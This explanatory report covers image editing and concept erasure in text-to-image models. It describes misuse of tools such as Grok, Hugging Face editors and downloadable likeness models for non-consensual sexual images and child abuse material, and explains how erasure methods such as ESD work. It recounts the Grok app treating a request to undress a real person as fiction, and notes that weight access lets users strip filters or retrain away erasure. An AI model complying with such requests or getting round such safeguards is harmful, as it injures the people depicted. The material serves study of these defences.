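# Image editing and concept erasure in text-to-image models: how they are misused and what protection erasure gives

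## What are image editing and concept erasure, and which images are unwanted?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many also do image editing, which means changing an existing picture, often a photograph, usually by following a written instruction. People use these models for illustration, advertising, storyboards and amusement. The models also produce pictures that are illegal, or that the people shown or the owners of copied work do not want.

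Concept erasure changes a trained model, or steers it while it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a named character or a painter's style. The aim is to remove that concept while affecting the model's other outputs as little as possible.

### From prompt to picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. Research on erasure has concentrated on one of them, Stable Diffusion, released in 2022. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the model into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network, guided by those numbers, turns noise into a compressed outline of a picture. An image decoder expands that outline into pixels.

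The compression saves computing. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, pointed out that training the strongest diffusion models directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time, and that producing 50,000 pictures took about five days on one processor. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks. One network shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, and the other, the image decoder, restores the picture from the grid. If the first network shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64. All the denoising happens on that grid.

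To train the denoising network, developers take captioned pictures, compress them and spoil them with a known amount of noise. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, give the recipe as

z_t = √α_t · z_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where z_0 is the compressed picture, ε is random noise and α_t sets the mixture at step t: near 1 the picture is almost intact, near 0 almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives z_t, the step number and the encoded caption, and has to predict ε. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

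Generation reverses this process. The program starts with a grid of pure noise. The network predicts how much of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of that noise. These two steps repeat, between 25 and 1,000 times in the models available to Rombach and colleagues. The decoder then turns the result into the finished picture in one pass.

The words of the prompt enter at every step, through layers that engineers call cross-attention. Each location on the grid supplies a query, each piece of the prompt supplies a key and a value, and the location takes in the values in proportion to how well its query matches their keys:

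Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is their length, and softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), this lets each location draw on the parts of the prompt that matter to it. For example, the patch that is turning into a car draws on the word "car".

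However, a model can draw things that the prompt does not name. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", but the layers through which parts of the picture influence one another contributed car-like features to both pictures. Blocking a word therefore does not remove the model's ability to draw what the word names.

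Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which has the network predict the noise twice at every step and combines the results:

prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The unconditional term is the noise the network predicts with an empty prompt, and the conditional term is the noise it predicts with the user's prompt. Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction in which the prompt changes the prediction. The guidance scale w sets how far to move in that direction. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the formula gives the conditional prediction, and values above 1 are meant to overshoot it. For example, if the unconditional and conditional predictions at some point on the grid are 0.2 and 0.5, a scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1.

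*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method, using category labels such as dog breeds instead of sentences. Ho and Salimans trained a single network to make both predictions by withholding the label at random. (Their formula counts the scale from zero, so their w is one less than the w above.) They found that stronger guidance makes each picture fit its label better but also makes the pictures more alike. Several erasure methods use the same arithmetic with the sign reversed, so that the difference between the two predictions steers the image away from a concept.

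Many newer models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion and flow matching as one process for erasure, since both start from noise and repeatedly apply a learned update. Autoregressive models differ more from diffusion because they build a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. Some recent editors combine autoregressive models with diffusion.

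### Four ways to obtain a picture

Users can produce an image with a text-to-image model in four ways, which differ mainly in how much information they provide about a real person or object.

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a prompt alone, so what appears in the picture has to come from the training data. The model may well reproduce a film star, whose captioned photographs are all over the internet, but it is very unlikely to reproduce a private person. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an alarm clock. Given a detailed description of one particular yellow clock, including the numeral on its face, the model produced a different yellow clock.

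Inpainting changes part of an existing picture. The user masks that part, and the model fills it in to match its surroundings. For example, a photographer can use it to replace the background behind a sitter. Everything outside the mask, including any face there, stays genuine, which makes the invented part more believable.

Editing by instruction needs no mask. The user supplies a picture and a sentence, and the model has to infer what to change and what to leave alone. Zang and colleagues list 21 kinds of edit, from adding or removing an object to changing a person's pose or the camera angle. Some recent models both generate and edit pictures. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, trained one network that generates a picture from text alone and edits an existing picture if one is supplied with the text. They put much of their effort into keeping a character recognisable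 over a series of edits, which they checked by comparing facial features before and after. Editing has also become more consistent in closed services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says the model now keeps more of the original detail when a user changes the setting or style.

The fourth way is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. Ruiz and colleagues showed that three to five casual snapshots of a subject were typically enough for a model to learn to depict it. Training links the subject to a rare word, which users can then include in prompts to generate images of the subject in scenes where nobody photographed it. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, stores the change in a small add-on file that users can share.

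Ruiz and colleagues tested their method on thirty subjects, including backpacks, stuffed animals, dogs and cats. Within a year, Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) described the technique as a threat when applied to faces. In *Anti-DreamBooth*, they proposed that people add faint noise to their photographs before posting them, so that fine-tuning on them fails. Work on this defence continues, for instance in *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026). Meanwhile, several photographs and a training run are less often needed, because an instruction-based editor can reproduce a likeness from a single picture.

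### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model stays on its owner's computers. The user sends a prompt, and perhaps a photograph, to a service and gets back a picture or a refusal. The owner can add checks at any step and tighten them at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the weights, or numbers set by training) and run or alter the model on their own machine. The user can then remove any protection that lies outside the parameters.

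The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that withheld explicit pictures, but the code was public, and Gandikota and colleagues note that the filter was easy to disable. Zheng and colleagues conclude more generally that a user who runs the model directly can bypass prompt filters, checks on the finished picture and steering applied during generation.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. They sent the same editing requests to hosted editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and to a copy of Alibaba's open-weight editor that they ran themselves. The local copy refused nothing, while Google's and OpenAI's services refused many of the requests. Alibaba's hosted version, built on the same open model, blocked only a few. Hosting lets a company check requests, but the company may make little use of that ability.

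Protection built into a model's parameters remains when someone downloads the model. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Three years later, Zheng and colleagues make a weaker claim. They assume a user who tries every wording of a prompt but doesn't change the parameters, and they exclude retraining because it can in principle restore what a developer has erased or filtered out. This is a large exclusion because, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports, people have already fine-tuned several image models to produce illegal content, and a little additional training can often undo the removal of unsafe knowledge.

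A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly. Open weights also support research, including most research on erasure, because people outside a company can edit a model's parameters only if they have access to them.

### The images that people object to

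Five kinds of picture account for most of the complaints.

- Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII): sexual or intimate pictures of an identifiable person, made or shared without consent. It includes nudification, the alteration of a photograph so that a clothed person appears undressed. The person shown objects, because the picture exposes and humiliates them even when everyone knows it to be false.
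- Child sexual abuse material (CSAM): children, their families and the criminal law object, because such pictures sexualise children whether or not a camera was involved.
- Deceptive pictures: the people impersonated and the people fooled object, because the pictures serve fraud, blackmail or defamation.
- Violent or hateful pictures: the groups under attack object, as do viewers who come across them unprepared and platforms whose rules forbid them.
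- Copied characters and styles: studios and artists object, because a model trained on their work can now turn out substitutes for it.

The first three appear together in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published in February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report documents growing criminal use of generated content and finds that personalised deepfake pornography disproportionately targets women and girls. On copied styles, Gandikota and colleagues describe how users found they could imitate an artist by adding the artist's name to a prompt, which could devalue the original work. The researchers saw the styles of living artists reproduced, but no direct copies of particular works.

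Companies divide unwanted images into finer categories. The test set of Yang and colleagues has eleven categories derived from OpenAI's content policy, including self-harm, harassment, political content, health and spam. Papers on erasure tend to use shorter lists of things that are visible in an image. For example, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists nudity, violence, hate imagery and drug paraphernalia.

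What makes a picture wrong is often not visible in it. A nude of a woman who never posed can look exactly like one of a consenting model. A forged photograph of a politician shaking hands contains nothing offensive, and the harm comes from people believing it. Erasure limits what a model can draw, so it suits a cartoon character or a painter's style fairly well. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), it has to target a substitute, usually nudity in general, and for most deceptive pictures there is no obvious concept to erase.

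### Where erasure stands among the safeguards

Developers can intervene before training, after it, or around each request.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does | Can a user with the weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before training | Removes pictures of the concept from the training set | Not by deleting a component, but further training can add the concept |
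| Erasure in the weights | After training, before release | Alters the parameters so that the model stops producing the concept | Not by deleting a component, but further training can bring the concept back |
| Prompt filter | Before each generation | Rejects or rewrites a request | Yes |
| Steering during generation | At each denoising step | Pushes the picture away from the concept | Yes |
| Output filter | After each generation | Withholds a finished picture that a classifier flags | Yes |

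If developers rely on filtering the training data, they have to train the model again whenever they discover another unwanted concept. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a set cleared of explicit pictures took 150,000 hours of processor time, according to Gandikota and colleagues. The main attraction of erasure in the weights is that it works on the finished model and takes far less computation. Filters around the request take even less and are easy to update, and they may be enough for a closed service. Developers also combine measures. Batifol and colleagues report using classifier-based filtering and adversarial training, which means training against deliberately difficult cases, to keep FLUX.1 Kontext from producing NCII and CSAM. Watermarks and other ways of tracing a picture to its source help investigators, but only once the picture exists, as Kim and Qi observe.

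The term "erasure" is used for methods in two rows of the table. Kim and Qi count steering during generation as erasure, whereas Zheng and colleagues class it with the external safeguards that a user can strip out. Someone who claims to have erased a concept may therefore mean a safeguard that a user could remove after downloading the model.

The term "concept" is just as broad. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, apply it to anything from a single landmark to an artistic style, a category such as violence or an abstraction such as freedom. They distinguish erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance when a person invokes a legal right to deletion. Erasure has no such list of examples, because the model learned a concept like nudity from an unknown share of billions of pictures. Erasure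 methods instead assume that the model represents the concept separately enough from everything else to suppress it alone.

Kim and Qi put the goal of erasure into one line:

SD(y_erase) ∉ {x_erase}

SD(y) is the picture that Stable Diffusion makes from prompt y, y_erase is a prompt that includes the unwanted concept, and x_erase is any picture typical of that concept. The requirement is that asking for the concept should not produce it. This covers only prompts that include the concept, so it leaves out innocent-looking prompts that lead to it anyway. It also leaves out editing, where the user supplies a picture. The likeness then comes from the uploaded photograph, so removing a person's name and face from the model would not by itself keep that person out of the result.

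## How are editing tools misused, and who is harmed?

An image editor takes a person's likeness from a photograph the user uploads, so anyone whose picture is online can become its subject. In most of the misuse researchers have recorded, the user wants the model to undress or sexualise a woman. The evidence comes mainly from the many public images posted on X around the start of 2026, an experiment on the hosting site Hugging Face, counts of downloadable models of real people, and the work of a British charity that searches for sexual images of children.

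### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. Grok has its own account on X, and a user could mention it in a reply to someone else's post and ask it to change the photograph there. Grok would then post the altered picture publicly. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly always to another person's post, and at least a quarter of all the posts asked for a picture.

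X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Requests then multiplied. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. This was a fourteenfold rise, but the new feature and Musk's posts came too close together to separate their effects.

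Many of the people in the pictures were not famous. Conger and colleagues found everyday users of X as well as influencers, musicians and actresses. Only 6% of the 20,000 images that Bouchaud sampled from the last week of December showed public figures. Some of the others showed teenagers, mostly girls, who had asked Grok to make a harmless change to their own photograph. Men then replied asking Grok to sexualise or degrade the girl, and Grok produced those pictures too. The sample also contained Nazi and Islamic State propaganda, so Grok also failed to block harmful requests that were not sexual.

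The company was slow to act. By 3 January Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was under way (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot's post is weak evidence that engineers were working on a fix. Bouchaud found that most of the images were still online. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images.

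### How many of the images were sexual?

Three teams estimated the share, each with a different sample and a different idea of what to count.

| Who | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, drawn at random | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
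| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |

Conger and colleagues at the Times used two AI models, one to find images that contained women and the other to identify sexual images. The reporters then checked a selection by eye. They call their estimate of 41% conservative. Applied to all 4.4 million images, it gives 1.8 million.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, used AI to help classify its random sample and counted 12,995 sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which applies the sample's share of sexualised images to about 4.6 million images over a slightly longer period, giving an estimate of just over three million.

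The gap of 24 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, because a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error below one point. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. The Center included men and children, and it counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same share held in the Center's sample, its figure for women alone would be about 53%, which would halve the gap. The Center's inclusion of all swimwear and the Times's deliberate caution probably account for most of the rest.

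None of these figures measures how many images were non-consensual. A classifier can detect a bikini, but not whether the person wearing it asked for the picture. For example, Musk's picture of himself would fall within the Center's definition. People mostly prompted Grok in replies to other users' posts, so consent was probably rare, but no team measured it.

The estimate for children is even less certain. The Center extrapolated its total of 23,338 sexualised images of likely children from 101 found in its sample. Sampling error alone puts the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from appearance adds greater uncertainty. Bouchaud, working with mostly earlier images, found that 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, most of them not in revealing clothes. A manual check of that group found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, a share of all the images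 less than a third as large as the Center's. At either rate, Grok published thousands of such pictures.

### What the restrictions stopped

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X would also stop users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). By then several governments had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

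The new rules partly worked. In the following week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions also did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

In late January, CBS News reporters tested the free Grok app and the version for verified users on X with photographs of a colleague who had agreed to the test (*X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*, 2026). Both produced pictures of the colleague in a transparent bikini, through connections in Britain, Belgium and the United States. The app replied that it had no information on who was in the photograph or whether that person had consented, and gave this as grounds for treating the request as fiction. xAI answered the reporters'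 questions with what looked like an automatic message accusing the media of lying.

A handful of trials with one person's photographs show that ordinary users could still get such pictures after X had announced a block for everyone, but they cannot establish how often the restrictions failed. The fall in public images is also hard to interpret, because the Times had counted images from public posts and could not do the same for the app. If some users moved to the app, the public count would fall further than the abuse did.

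### Editing tools on Hugging Face

X ran Grok as a closed service and could change its rules overnight, but open-weight editors reach the public through many small operators. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, hosts more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces", which are demos that anyone can run in a browser. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026) reports three tests of what happens in practice.

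Bouchaud and Semenzin looked for safeguards in the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, taking up to 100 from each. They used a language model to examine the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's words or uploaded photograph. Where a check existed, it was usually the filter that came with Stable Diffusion.

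A missing filter would matter little if the models themselves could not produce nudity, either because developers had filtered the training data or because they had erased the concept. In the second test, the researchers therefore gave each of the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress the person, with no attempt at evasion. Seven of the models returned an undressed version. The test was small, with only one request and one picture, but a working safeguard should block at least a request this simple.

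For the third test, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded users' requests. The Spaces had no sexual branding and returned an error message to every user instead of a picture. In one week the researchers collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand. They classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of those, 83% (about 61% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests.

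The researchers have published two different figures for requests targeting minors. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, which is about 53 requests, or 4.9% of the full 1,081. The project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), lists 6.7% without repeating that it refers only to sexual requests, so readers can easily mistake it for a share of all requests. In August, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a technical note on finding such tools automatically, gave "up to 4.5%" without naming the base or explaining the change. If the base is all requests, 4.5% is about 49 requests, and a few reclassified cases would account for the difference from 53. If the base is sexual requests only, the number falls to about 36, and the researchers must have revised their count.

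Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the 73% as a lower bound, since their Spaces did not advertise sexual uses. That is reasonable for tools of this kind on this site, but not for image editing in general. Any large commercial editor can remove a background, so it is people whose requests those editors refuse who have a reason to look for an unfiltered one. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so a few people could have sent a large part of the requests. They also could not tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real, because some may have been AI-generated.

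### Downloadable models of real people

Users can also download models already fine-tuned to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied Civitai, a site where people share image models, and collected every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". There were 34,439 of these models by the end of 2024, four in five of them LoRA add-ons, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. An initial check suggested that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

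Uploaders added nearly 2,400 such models in December 2024 alone. The rate had jumped in August, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight model with better picture quality than its predecessors. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. A small group uploaded many of the "Celebrity" models. In total, 2,804 users had uploaded at least one, and one user had uploaded 975.

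Hawkins and colleagues manually reviewed more than 15,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face and found about 2,080 that depict real people. Of these, 96% depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined suggested that the subject had consented. The "Celebrity" tag was also applied loosely. More than a thousand models carried a tag for Instagram, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

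It is harder to establish how many of these models are used to make sexual pictures. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", but well under 1% carried an explicit one such as "nude". The low figure may be a poor measure of use, because Civitai at that time banned suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit descriptions. The researchers did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons. Download counts do not measure how many pictures were made either, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of images with it.

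In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned all models of real people. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that it deleted at least 50,000. Users had already begun to organise an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face soon afterwards. That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, though the reporter may have missed some. The ban therefore probably reduced the number of models that were easily available, but it could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

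### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts search for CSAM, assess it against British law and have it taken down. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic abuse. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-made images. Most of the change from the year before was in videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443. Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into the most serious category in British law.

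Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that analysts found 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025. Some showed children under two (IWF, 2026).

That comparison needs some care, because 2025 appears to have been a low year for still images. In March, IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) described the 8,029 images and videos as a 14% rise, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the charity counted the same way each year, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while video grew from almost nothing. The pace in the first half of 2026 would still be a record, at nearly twice the rate of 2024.

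The numbers cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they also rise when analysts search harder or receive more tips. They don't show how many children are depicted, because some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. AI-made material also remains a small proportion of all the CSAM that IWF analysts deal with.

Synthetic images of child abuse still involve real children. Offenders train models on photographs of actual abuse, and the images are now so realistic that analysts often recognise one as synthetic only because they already know the victim in it. Other images are made from ordinary photographs of children who have never been abused in person.

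Some of these children report it themselves. Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets people under 18 in Britain report sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to say if they think an image is fake. The service received 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the pictures were illegal in 221 of the 2025 cases and 268 of the 2026 cases, but the judgement that they were fake came from the children. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, said that children who contact Childline about such pictures are often frightened and ashamed. The IWF warns that others can use the pictures for extortion.

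These reports come only from children who know of the service and are willing to use it. Surveys reach a wider group, but the available ones use looser measures. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither figure measures the share of teenagers who have been victims, because many students can hear of the same picture, and "experienced" may include having seen a deepfake of somebody else.

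### How common is the abuse overall?

This evidence does not show what share of generative AI use goes to making NCII. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers treat deepfakes, claims that AI-made NCII probably accounts for more than half, based largely on the Grok studies and a 2023 estimate that up to 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic. But the Grok studies cover only pictures that one chatbot posted publicly over about two weeks, most of them during a craze. The 2023 estimate covers only deepfake videos, and most use of generative AI involves no deepfakes.

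To estimate prevalence properly, researchers would need a total, such as the number of edits people make across all services in a month, and a way to recognise the edits made without consent. The owner of a closed service could count its own requests, but no one can count the pictures that people make on their own computers with open-weight models. Researchers also can't see most private channels, so their samples can miss a picture that a schoolboy sends to ten classmates, even though it can do great harm.

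Women and girls are the large majority of targets in every sample, even though the teams used different methods on different sites. Both the Grok sample and the Hugging Face experiment suggest that most victims of editing are private people. The downloadable models more often depict famous people, such as actresses and musicians, probably because these models attract more users and because training one requires a supply of photographs.

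### Harm to the viewer and harm to the person shown

The word "deepfake" covers both a forged speech by a politician and a nudified photograph of a classmate. Qiwei and colleagues separate harm to the viewer from harm to the person shown. Viewers are harmed when a false picture deceives them and they lose money, vote differently or stop trusting genuine evidence. The person shown is harmed when their likeness is used in a way they did not agree to, whether or not any viewer is fooled. One picture can do both, as when a faked scandal deceives voters and injures the politician.

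The distinction matters because whether a picture is genuine and whether it is acceptable are separate questions, as their examples illustrate.

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | An artist's nude self-portrait | A nudified photograph |
| Made with a camera | Consensual pornography | A private photograph shared by a former partner |

A detector or a watermark can tell the rows apart. For sexual pictures, the harm depends on the column.

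A label reading "AI-made" does little for the person in a nudified photograph, because it leaves the picture up and corrects a false belief that the viewer may never have held. Forums that trade in sexual deepfakes already mark them as fake. In 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, found labelling inappropriate for such images because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing them. In the Grok episode, the women demanded that X take the pictures down even though viewers had every reason to know they were artificial. Every picture came from the account of a well-known chatbot, often directly below the original photograph.

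A label can help the victim, because proof that a picture is fake removes part of the damage if an employer or a parent believes it is real. But Qiwei and colleagues point out that labelling can also do harm. A platform that treats disclosure as sufficient may leave up a picture whose maker has declared it to be AI-made. And if a detector labels a leaked private photograph as genuine, the victim loses the chance to deny it. They recommend that platforms use detection internally to flag sexual pictures of real people for removal, without showing the public a label.

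They also argue that researchers have neglected the second kind of harm. Of 39 highly cited papers on defences against synthetic images, 34 did not mention NCII, five mentioned it in passing and none designed a defence for it. This is partly because the search for papers required words such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark". Papers with those words are mostly about telling real pictures from fake ones, so the search would rarely have included work on preventing fake pictures from being made, including most work on concept erasure.

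Erasure targets the right step, image generation, because an image that a model cannot produce harms neither the viewer nor the person depicted. But Qiwei and colleagues consider it insufficient for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because it relies on whoever runs the model wanting to keep the safeguard. Many operators of open-weight models do not want to keep it.

Supporters of technical defences argue that they are useful even if determined abusers can defeat them, because many abusers are casual. Teenagers and former partners, for instance, may give up if making a picture takes skill or effort. There is some support for this from X, where the number of images dropped sharply once Grok's account served only paying users, even though the app remained available to anyone who looked for it.

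## How does concept erasure work?

Erasure methods fall into three families. Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little further until it stops drawing the concept. Closed-form editing calculates new values for some of the parameters directly, without training. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and intervenes each time the model makes a picture. The main methods in all three families use the model's response to text prompts to identify what to suppress, so a developer doesn't have to collect pictures of the concept, which is a considerable advantage when possessing such pictures is illegal.

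### Fine-tuning

The standard example is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains the model to steer its output away from the unwanted concept when a prompt names it, by reversing classifier-free guidance.

The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The trainable copy starts to generate a picture of the concept and stops partway, while the picture is still noisy.
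2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into a target.
4. The program adjusts the trainable copy so that its own prediction for the concept's name moves closer to the target.

The target is

target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

where η sets the strength of the erasure. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds, with one unfinished picture in each.

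For example, suppose that increasing one number in the prediction moves the picture towards the concept. If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for that number without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the target at η = 1 is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1.

Guidance then enlarges the change. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's combined prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45. If training reaches its target exactly and the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, the erased model's combined prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05. When a user asks for the erased concept, guidance now pushes the picture away from it as strongly as it pushed toward it in the original model.

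The formula for the target comes from a statement about probabilities. The aim is a new model that produces a picture x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

where P_old(c | x) is the probability, under the original model, that picture x shows concept c. Dividing by this term makes a picture rarer the more clearly it shows the concept. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and taking gradients (the direction in which each quantity rises fastest) removes the constants:

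∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η × [∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x)]

A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, and the factor is the same for every term, so replacing each gradient with its noise prediction gives the training target.

The developer also has to choose which layers to train. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. It is suited to erasing an artist's style, which users normally request by name. The other version, ESD-u, changes all the remaining layers of the denoising network. It is suited to erasing nudity, which the model may draw even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from images in other artists' styles, whereas ESD-x left those images mostly unchanged.

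In a test of the erasure method ESD-x, thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that another picture was by the same artist. Real works by that artist averaged 3.85. The model's imitations averaged 3.21 before erasure, slightly above real works by a similar artist, and 1.12 after it.

The researchers tested the erasure of nudity with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in only 134 after ESD-u had changed the model with a thousand small updates. It found them in 417 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had trained from the start on filtered data, a very expensive process.

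ESD-u was less consistent on objects. The researchers erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check whether the model could still draw each one. On average, the classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of the original model's pictures and 12.6% of the erased model's. But it still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures made after churches were erased, because the model had often removed the crosses and kept the building. Raising η makes erasure more thorough but does more damage to other subjects.

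Concept Ablation, another fine-tuning method, trains the model to treat the unwanted concept like a broader category, according to Kim and Qi, so a request for a particular painter's style might give an ordinary painting. ESD specifies only what to move away from, so what appears instead is harder to predict. Some methods train the text encoder rather than the denoising network.

Fine-tuning requires some computing once, but it adds nothing to the time needed to generate each image. The erased model has no separate component that someone who downloads it could switch off, but they may be able to download the original model instead. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, was already public when ESD appeared. For open-weight models, this protection therefore depends on developers erasing the concept before the first release.

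### Closed-form editing

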